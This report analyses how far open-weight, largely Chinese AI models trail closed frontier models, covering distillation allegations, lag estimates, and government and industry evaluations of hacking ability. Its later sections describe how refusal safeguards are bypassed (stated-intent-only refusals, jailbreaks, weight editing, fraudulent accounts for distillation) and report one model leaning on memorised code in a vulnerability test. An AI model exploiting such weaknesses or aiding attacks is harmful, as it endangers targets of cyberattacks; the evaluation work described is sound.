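Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks.

In the period these estimates cover, post-training took much less compute than pre-training and could raise scores considerably. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4e24 FLOP to train and R1 took 4.0e24, about 18% more. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, the first V3 scored 132.3 and the May 2025 update to R1 scored 139.6. That seven-point rise equals the average gap between open and closed models at the time. The comparison slightly overstates the gain from post-training, because DeepSeek also improved V3 between the two releases.

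Open developers have concentrated on this stage. genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, summarises Moonshot's view that over the previous two years the open-source community moved quickly on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning but hardly increased the scale of pre-training. Most open models had stayed at around a trillion parameters.

This could explain why K3 looked stronger on some tests than on others. thezvi reports an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind the frontier, and thezvi judges its post-training to be closer. Pre-training supplies much of a model's general knowledge, while post-training can target particular skills, including those that popular benchmarks test. A developer whose post-training is closer to the frontier than its pre-training would therefore lag less on public coding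 tests than on unfamiliar problems, and the held-out results show this pattern.

### Distillation

#### What the US government alleges

Distillation is the one source of efficiency that clearly favours followers, because they can learn from a stronger model and the leader has none to learn from. Strictly, it means training a small model on the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token. Other companies normally see only the finished answers from Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so they train on those or use the stronger model to grade their own model's attempts.

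The American companies ban using their models to build competitors. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

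In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that DeepSeek used such campaigns to train V3 and R1. The companies allegedly sent their requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies, switched routes when one was blocked, and tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning. The agencies also think the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the advisory also lists the models each company targeted.

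China had already rejected the accusation in April, when it appeared in a White House memo. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations* quotes the embassy as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". Neither statement addresses the details Anthropic published, such as the number of accounts.

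#### How much of the catching up it explains

The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and say that it significantly shortens development and cuts its cost, but their summary gives no figure for either saving. The accounts and exchanges are good evidence of large-scale distillation, but they cannot show how far behind Chinese models would be without it.

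Ho tried to estimate the effect from public cases. Not much data is necessary, since DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 10,000 tokens, as Ho assumes for MiniMax's share, they came to about 160 billion. That is 40 times as much, though only about 1% of the text on which Moonshot pre-trained K2. DeepSeek's results also show the limits:

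| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

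Even the smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH, but it lost more than half on the two harder tests. An estimate based on MATH alone would therefore make distillation look many times more powerful than an estimate based on GPQA would. Ho tentatively guesses that, across a broad set of tests, distillation makes compute go several times further. That would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Distillation also cannot fully replace reinforcement learning, for which a company still has to build its own practice tasks and run its own training.

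Other analysts also treat distillation as one cause among several. scaling01 noticed that Chinese models improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index from about August to October 2025, and considered whether large-scale distillation began then. But the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers were training for the index's tests, or if following is easier than leading. thezvi calls distillation from Claude part of K3's story but "nothing close to the whole story".

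The timing supports thezvi's judgement about K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on the best outputs of Claude Fable. But Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Fable's answers could have improved the last stage of K3's training but can hardly have shaped the pre-training of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

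Distillation may also affect what a model can do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 was weak at writing exploits because Anthropic's filters block such requests, so Claude's answers contained few examples to learn from. If so, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. The explanation is plausible but untested, and Moonshot may have trained K3 less on hacking.

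### Whether followers can keep up

A gap in compute can be converted into a lag in months with a few simplifying assumptions. Suppose that models with equal effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, are equally able. Suppose also that effective compute grows by a factor of G each year on both sides. If the leader has R times the follower's compute, and distillation and copying make the follower E times more efficient than the leader, then

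lag in years = log(R / E) / log(G).

The values below are illustrations. Tenfold is Ho's compute gap, and fourfold stands for "several times".

| Leader's compute advantage | Follower's extra efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | None | 10 times | 12 months |
| 10 times | 4 times | 10 times | 4.8 months |
| 20 times | 4 times | 10 times | 8.4 months |
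| 10 times | 4 times | 5 times | 6.8 months |

So a tenfold gap in compute is compatible with a benchmark lag of about five months, provided followers get something from the leaders that the leaders don't get in return. On these numbers, ending that advantage would add about seven months to the lag, and doubling the compute gap would add three to four months. In the last row, slower progress at the frontier lengthens the lag even though the compute gap stays the same.

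#### The case for a longer lag

Closed developers are raising their spending quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This growth does not widen the gap if everyone gets the same share, but US export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chip production is behind. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

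Leaders could also widen the gap by using their best models to speed up their research. In April 2026, Ho called these gains noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

Closed developers could also make distillation harder by selling their strongest models only to selected customers, or by getting better at detecting accounts that harvest answers. Kratsios expects detection to improve. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) argues that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as it does.

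The lag in open weights would grow, too, if the companies behind the best open models stopped publishing them. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source the path forward in a July 2024 essay, but the company later drew back from that strategy. Baidu, by contrast, opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after R1 came out.

#### The case for a steady or shorter lag

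Developers behind the frontier have kept pace so far despite having much less compute. Ho found that the training compute of Chinese and open models had fallen somewhat further behind the frontier, but their lag on the ECI had stayed roughly constant. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. The US government alleges that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 chips. If so, the compute gap is smaller than the controls were meant to make it.

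scaling01's trends for individual companies point both ways. On the ECI, Anthropic has been gaining 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, Z.ai 16, and OpenAI and Moonshot about 14 each. If those rates continue, Chinese developers will fall further behind Anthropic and roughly keep up with OpenAI. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027.

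Straight-line forecasts of this kind deserve little confidence. Dborin's line reached zero on 3 December 2026, when the best open model was still 93 days behind. Ho forecasts that the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years and is hard to predict after that. Kimi K3 was released three months later, and its preliminary ECI score fell on the existing Chinese trend line, which is consistent with Ho's forecast.

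On the evidence so far, the lag seems more likely to stay at several months than to disappear or jump to several years. It is most likely to grow if closed developers cut off distillation while the compute gap widens.

### Why efficiency gains also favour the largest developers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that falling training costs need not erode the leaders' advantage. Cheaper chips and better algorithms both lower the cost of training a model to a given level of performance, which has two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach that level. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, can reach a higher level for the same money.

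Suppose that one company can buy 100 units of compute and another 10, and that training becomes ten times as efficient. The smaller company can now build what only the larger one could build before. The larger company is still ahead, because it can now build something that would previously have taken 1,000 units.

Epoch's figures show the access effect clearly. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored higher, with less than a sixth of the compute. The performance effect is less certain because it depends on efficient methods working at the largest scale and on ability continuing to rise with compute. Ho points out that some innovations, including the Transformer, give larger gains to those with more compute, which would strengthen the leaders' position. But a developer can also use a great deal of compute and gain little from it, as happened with Grok 4.

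Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the developers with the most compute to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. They therefore want those developers to test their models for emerging risks and share the results, and governments to prepare for the same capabilities to spread widely. Publishing weights speeds up that spread, because others then don't have to train their own model to reach the same level.

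## The lag in cyberattack capability

Efforts to keep AI from attackers are mainly about hacking, and several teams have directly tested how well open-weight models can hack. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best of them were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight models in that estimate matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed a sudden jump in the ability to write exploits, and at the end of August Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had a good part of that ability.

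### Short tasks and simulated networks

Testers measure hacking ability in two ways, one of which is to give a model short, self-contained problems and check whether it solves them. AISI has 96 of these, graded by the experience a person would need. The easiest suit someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest usually take a specialist with at least ten years' experience. CAISI uses 285 difficult puzzles from a training site run by Arizona State University.

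ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests AI models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to write the most powerful exploit it can. Each flaw is worth up to 16 points, depending on how much control the exploit gains. All 16 require arbitrary code execution, the ability to make the program run any instructions the attacker chooses.

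The other kind of test, which AISI calls a cyber range, is a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" (TLO) imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four separate parts. The attack has 32 steps, which the model must complete in order, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The score is the average number of steps the model completes within 100 million tokens over ten runs.

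TLO is easier to attack than a well-run company network. It has no security staff or defensive software, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and AISI built in a path to the goal. A model that completes TLO can probably take over a small, badly defended network once someone has given it initial access.

### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI tested the two open-weight models that seemed, at release, most likely to be the best at hacking. It used 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could compare the results with those of older models. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

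| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Lag | Closest closed model on TLO | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

AISI's headline figure of four to seven months leaves out DeepSeek's result on TLO. DeepSeek got less far on TLO than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The lag on TLO was therefore at least seven months, but AISI doesn't give an upper limit.

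GLM-5.2's match on short tasks looks fairly solid. It held at all four difficulty levels. When AISI repeated the comparison on all 96 tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens each, both open models still matched the same closed ones.

The comparison with 2025 is less certain. AISI published only a range, six to ten months, from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer figure depends on two models. One outside estimate falls between the two periods. According to 4o4 AI, which reproduces an issue of Clark's newsletter, researchers put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. They used time horizons, as METR does, and had ten professional hackers estimate how long the tasks in a new set of 291 would take a person.

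AISI treats the TLO result as weaker evidence than its results on the short tasks, because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns that it can't predict from the result whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### CAISI on GLM-5.2

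CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month, rating their hacking skill as similar. Opus 4.6 was a little over four months older, while CAISI put GLM-5.2's lag in overall capabilities at about six months. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier at hacking than it was in general. This is bad for denial, which needs the lag in hacking to be longer than the overall lag.

CAISI's hacking score combines ExploitBench, the Arizona puzzles and some older benchmarks. It supports AISI's four-month lag for short tasks, but it is not evidence about the longer lag on TLO because CAISI's tests do not include a simulated network. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on the puzzles, compared with 48% for Opus 4.8 and 71% for GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench it scored 21%, about half of GPT-5.5's score.

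Other testers saw a smaller difference. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models on short security tasks. According to The Next Web, SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Graphistry and Semgrep may have seen no gap where CAISI saw a large one because easier tests make it harder to tell models apart.

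### Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot published the weights. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test but was far behind the leading American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

On TLO, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine ended at about step 15 on average. Four publicly released closed models had already completed TLO, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven runs out of ten.

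UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months, which depends on what counts as catching up. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first, according to AISI's account of its April results. Moonshot published K3's weights 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model could complete such an attack at least once within four months. The assessment does not show that an open-weight model could do so reliably.

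The assessment was preliminary. K3 was difficult to host, so the testers ran only some of their tests and calculated its overall hacking score from ExploitBench alone. They tested the American models with some safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure how fast a skill spreads, but an ordinary customer, or an attacker with a customer's account, would get less help from those closed models than the testers did.

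### Why the lag is longer on long attacks

A small difference in skill has a larger effect over a long attack. Suppose one model completes each step with probability 0.98 and another with probability 0.95. Their scores on 70 separate tasks would be hard to tell apart. But the chance of completing 32 steps in a row is 0.98³², or 52%, for the first model and 0.95³², or 19%, for the second.

A model needs a success rate of almost 98% on every step to complete a cyber range in half its runs. An open-weight model may therefore match a closed model on short tasks months before it does so on a range.

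Real models can retry a failed step, so this calculation exaggerates the effect of random mistakes. Retrying doesn't help when a step is too hard for the model, and one such step blocks everything after it. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of TLO using slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI tested. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then got stuck. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

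The measured lag is also less precise on a cyber range. If several models get stuck at the same step, a small improvement that gets one of them past it can change its measured lag by months. With 70 tasks of different kinds, one task matters much less.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Mythos Preview raised AI hacking skill well beyond that of earlier models on a known date, so outsiders could count the days until an open-weight model had the same skill. Epoch AI confirmed the jump in June. Earlier models could rarely write exploits that gave arbitrary code execution, and Epoch judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws.

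| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff can use a version of Mythos Preview | −42 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected organisations | 0 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, of similar ability, to the public | 63 |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 | 70 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3 | 111 |
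| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | About 143 |

The last date is approximate because SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported on 14 August that the weights would follow within two weeks.

#### What Z.ai changed

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after GLM-5.2. The two models have the same design, and Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to more post-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately improved the model's ability to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. An open developer can therefore greatly improve a model's hacking skill without another large pre-training run.

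Z.ai published three comparisons of GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Baptista and Chen report two of them for Reuters. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws (84.5% to 83.8%), but much lower on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits (54.4% to 78.0%). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the third, in which GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks in six hours on ExploitGym, another test of writing exploits, and Mythos 5 solved 247.

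These results differ partly because CyberGym now leaves little room for a better model to stand out, and a lag calculated from it alone would be zero. Epoch AI found the same problem when it compared GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. Models were already scoring close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks in use that April, and the large difference between the two models appeared only on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

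#### Tests by outsiders

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company had expected other models to become able to write complete exploits on their own, as Mythos Preview can, and that "those models have now arrived."

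Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government IT agency, had more trouble measuring GLM-5.3. On 2 October, when GLM-5.3 had already been available for a month, the institute published a comparison of GLM-5.2 with two Claude models. It concluded that advanced exploit writing had so far spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that when the institute repeated the test on GLM-5.3, the model's ability to write attack code was more than twice its predecessor's.

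GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, less than a quarter of GLM-5.2's score. The institute checked the records and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted an exploit for scoring. It changed three settings that control how the test software handles the model's reasoning and ran the test again. GLM-5.3 now scored 8.34, GLM-5.2 scored 3.37, and Claude Opus 4.8, included for reference, scored 5.22. The institute could not say which setting had made the difference.

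Changing the settings raised the hacking score of Z.ai's new model nearly fourteenfold, with no change to its weights. The first run alone would have suggested that the model was worse at hacking than Z.ai's old one. Attackers can adjust the same settings on their own copy, so a low score is weak evidence that an open-weight model lacks a skill. Testing with poorly chosen settings makes open-weight models look further behind than they are.

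The published ExploitBench scores, as percentages of the maximum, are:

| Model | Weights | CAISI | Japan's institute | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% to 24% (July) | 21% | – |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% (July, with UK AISI) | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% (July) | 33% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% (July) | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% (July) | – | – |
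| GLM-5.3 | Open | About 61% (September) | 52% | 54% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | – | – | 78% |

The three scores for GLM-5.3 come from different procedures. Japan's institute mostly gave the model one attempt per task, while CAISI gave it three and counted the best. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai combined everything the model achieved on each task across three versions of the test. CAISI's 61% is therefore not clear evidence that GLM-5.3 outperforms Mythos Preview, which CAISI measured at 57% in July.

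All three scores are still much closer to Mythos Preview's than to the score of any earlier model in the table. By release matching, GLM-5.3 was about 143 days behind Mythos Preview on this test. Counting from the day Anthropic's staff could first use Mythos Preview adds six weeks.

GLM-5.3 did not match Mythos Preview in everything. In the Japanese test it achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 flaws. K3 had achieved it on none in July, but the best closed models averaged 20 in the same assessment. The institute also pointed out that ExploitBench runs V8 without a real browser's other protections, and that the flaws were already public. GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses of them.

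Irregular, an AI security company, found direct evidence of such memories in a separate test, in which it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so the effect on the lag may be small. But scores on known flaws probably overstate how well either kind of model would find undiscovered flaws.

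#### Irregular's long scenarios and Epoch's index

Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with many interdependent steps. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

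Irregular compared the result with a progression it had already seen in closed models, which began with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and continued through 2026. GLM-5.3's lag was about eight and a half months if it was only level with GPT-5.2, and shorter if it matched a later model. Either way, the result is compatible with AISI's finding that open-weight models fall further behind on long attacks.

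In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index that combines hacking benchmarks using the same method as the general index. GLM-5.3 scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

That figure could be counted back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights or from October. Six to seven months before the release, the best closed models included Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI had already rated GLM-5.2 level with those two on short tasks, and GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Six to seven months before October, the closed frontier was at or near Mythos Preview. Counting from October fits the ExploitBench scores better. It would also mean that the figure is the lag today and that the lag at release was about five months.

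### What the testers had to gain

Most of the companies that commented on GLM-5.3 had a reason to describe it as strong. Z.ai was selling it and presented it as a challenge to Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos. Anthropic had kept its own strongest hacking model from the public and wants safety tests for all powerful models. A dangerous open-weight rival supports both positions, although it also means that a competitor is catching up. Irregular works in AI security, so worrying results are good for its business.

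Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with strong hacking skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* treats the warning as a competitor's response.

It is harder to tell which result CAISI would prefer. The Commerce Department wants American models to lead, which would favour a long lag, but a government considering limits on Chinese models might prefer a short one, because it makes those models look more dangerous. CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench is the highest of the three, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts, which should raise the score even without bias.

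Epoch AI and the Japanese institute have less at stake, and neither sells a competing model. The institute had published the opposite conclusion four weeks earlier. The institute's score of 52% is two points below the 54% that Z.ai reported, which is the best reason to believe that Z.ai did not inflate its score.

The testers' findings overlap despite their different interests. CAISI, Irregular and Epoch AI all ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models at hacking. Z.ai's own figures show it well behind the best closed model at writing exploits, and Irregular also found that it trailed the leading models. The testers disagree about how many months it lags, and much of the difference comes from the kinds of test they used.

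### Why the lag before April did not predict the lag after it

As of July, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview, so AISI's lag figure of four to seven months could not show how long open developers would take to do so.

Two simple forecasts of when open-weight models will catch up agree until a closed model jumps ahead of trend. If followers copy whatever the leaders achieve after a fixed delay, the jump doesn't lengthen the wait. Open-weight models would reach Mythos Preview's level four to seven months after 7 April, between August and November 2026. If followers instead improve steadily at their own pace, a closed model that is seven months ahead of trend adds seven months to the wait. Open-weight models would then take 11 to 14 months, reaching that level between March and June 2027.

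The first forecast was right on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 arrived in less than five months, near the early end of the range. This is one jump on one test, and it favours the first forecast partly because Z.ai chose to train for hacking. The result on the long scenarios is less clear, because Irregular's comparison with closed models is consistent with a lag of more than eight months.

Release matching can also make the lag look short just after a jump in the closed frontier, before open-weight models have caught up. Any open-weight model that slightly beats the old frontier is matched with the new one. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. If no closed model from before April had reached 32%, K3 is matched with Mythos Preview and its lag is 111 days. But K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the capability that was new in Mythos Preview.

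The lag in hacking also depends on which skills a few developers decide to train. Z.ai more than doubled its model's ExploitBench score in two months of extra post-training. Moonshot instead cut hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that model's 64-day lag in general capability is a poor measure of how far open-weight models trail in hacking.

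## What attackers gain when weights are published: safeguards, cost and hardware

Published lags in hacking skill compare models when they are least likely to refuse. CAISI tested closed models with some safeguards switched off, and it had the chips and staff to run the open ones. An attacker has to obtain a model, get it to help and pay for the computing, so the delay before attackers can use a capability may be longer or shorter than the benchmark lag. Finding hardware adds time after an open-weight release, but an attacker who misuses an account on a closed service doesn't have to wait for that release.

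### Refusals in open-weight models

Refusal training is the only one of a closed model's safeguards that remains when weights are published, and people who download the weights can often undo it. AISI's testers barely needed to do so with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused a few short hacking tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but the refusals did not last. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network.

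GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests that CAISI sent it, on subjects such as sabotage and evading common defences. It still refused most of them when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. But it never refused to develop an exploit when CAISI had it work through ten ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 turns for each. The model apparently refused requests because they stated a criminal purpose, and an attacker has no reason to state one.

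This probably explains why SaferAI got a harsher result from the same model. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which can be used for medicine or weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. GLM-5.2 was a few months behind Opus 4.7 in ability, but an attacker who could not get past Opus's refusals would have found GLM-5.2 more useful.

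The same may be true in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI measured whether and how fully the models answered, but not whether the answers were correct, so the test gives little evidence of how much a would-be poisoner would learn. Still, it shows that GLM-5.2 often answers questions that Claude or GPT would decline, however many months behind it is.

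Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios. A month after the release, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to bypass those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the attacks, but its result fits what the government testers and SaferAI found in GLM-5.2. Claude may have resisted better without having better refusal training, because its safeguards can include classifiers, which Z.ai cannot attach to a file that people download. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but xAI and Google can patch them for every user.

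CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model, because it tested only prompts and left the weights unaltered. Since attackers can alter the weights, better refusal training in the next open-weight release would delay a determined attacker very little. Some companies are trying to add safeguards outside the model. Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small classifier that screens text and images against written rules. A hosting company could run it alongside an open-weight model, but an attacker with a private copy would leave it out.

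Chinese developers also have less reason than American ones to work on these refusals. Graham Webster of Stanford notes that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

### What an attack costs

AISI paired open models with closed models of similar hacking ability and compared their prices. A run on one of its simulated networks uses up to 100 million tokens. Among the short tasks, AISI counted only those that both models in a pair solved every time.

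| Closed model | Open-weight model | Network-attack run, closed | Network-attack run, open | Short task, closed | Short task, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | About $85 | $46 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About $85 | $1.19 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

GLM-5.2 cost about half as much as Opus 4.6 per run and 40% as much per task. DeepSeek cost 1/71 as much as Opus 4.5 per run and 1/45 as much per task. The models in each pair matched each other only on the short tasks. On the simulated network, DeepSeek did worse than a cheaper and weaker Claude model, so its $1.19 paid for a less successful attack.

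These are the prices each developer advertises for its own service. AISI ran the open models through other providers and says that actual computing costs may differ. An attacker who pays Z.ai $46 or DeepSeek $1.19 doesn't get unrestricted access, because either company can close the account. An attacker who wants privacy has to pay for chips instead.

Low prices let an attacker try more often. With $10,000, an attacker could make about 117 runs at Opus's price, 217 at GLM-5.2's or 8,400 at DeepSeek's. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack in one run out of ten. If its true success rate is p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

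1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten runs and 90% in 22. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten, so K3 would match their cost per success if each of its runs cost about a sixth or a seventh as much. However, the estimate of p is based on only one success in ten runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

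Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the model sometimes succeeds, not if it always stalls at the same step. On a real network, each failed run may also alert the defenders, which AISI's simulation doesn't penalise. Cheap models are therefore more useful for attacking thousands of badly defended organisations once each than for breaking into a particular bank.

Open-weight models can also help with more skilled attacks. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before they ship the update to users, so attackers can work out the flaw from the fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits, which only require the victim to do something like open a link, for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers have to finish the exploit before the update reaches users, and an open-weight model months behind the frontier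 can already do that. Even if defenders have a better closed model, users aren't protected until they get the update.

### Running a model with trillions of parameters

Kimi K3's weights are a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast, or roughly four and a half bits for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 uses only a small share of its parameters for any one token, but different tokens need different parameters, so the computer must hold all of them in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed.

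Nvidia's H200, one of the data-centre chips that CAISI rented to run GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Holding K3's weights would take 12 H200s, which means two of the usual eight-chip servers. The newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, so six would hold the weights, and one eight-chip server would have some room left for the text the model is working on. Assuming an H200 rents for $3 an hour, 12 cost about $26,000 a month. That would deter a casual criminal but not a successful ransomware gang or a government.

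A hosting company can charge much less per task than a lone attacker would spend running the model, because the company spreads its chips over many customers while the attacker pays for chips even when they are idle. If the attacker rents the chips, the cloud company knows who is paying and can end the rental, although it would first have to notice what the customer is doing.

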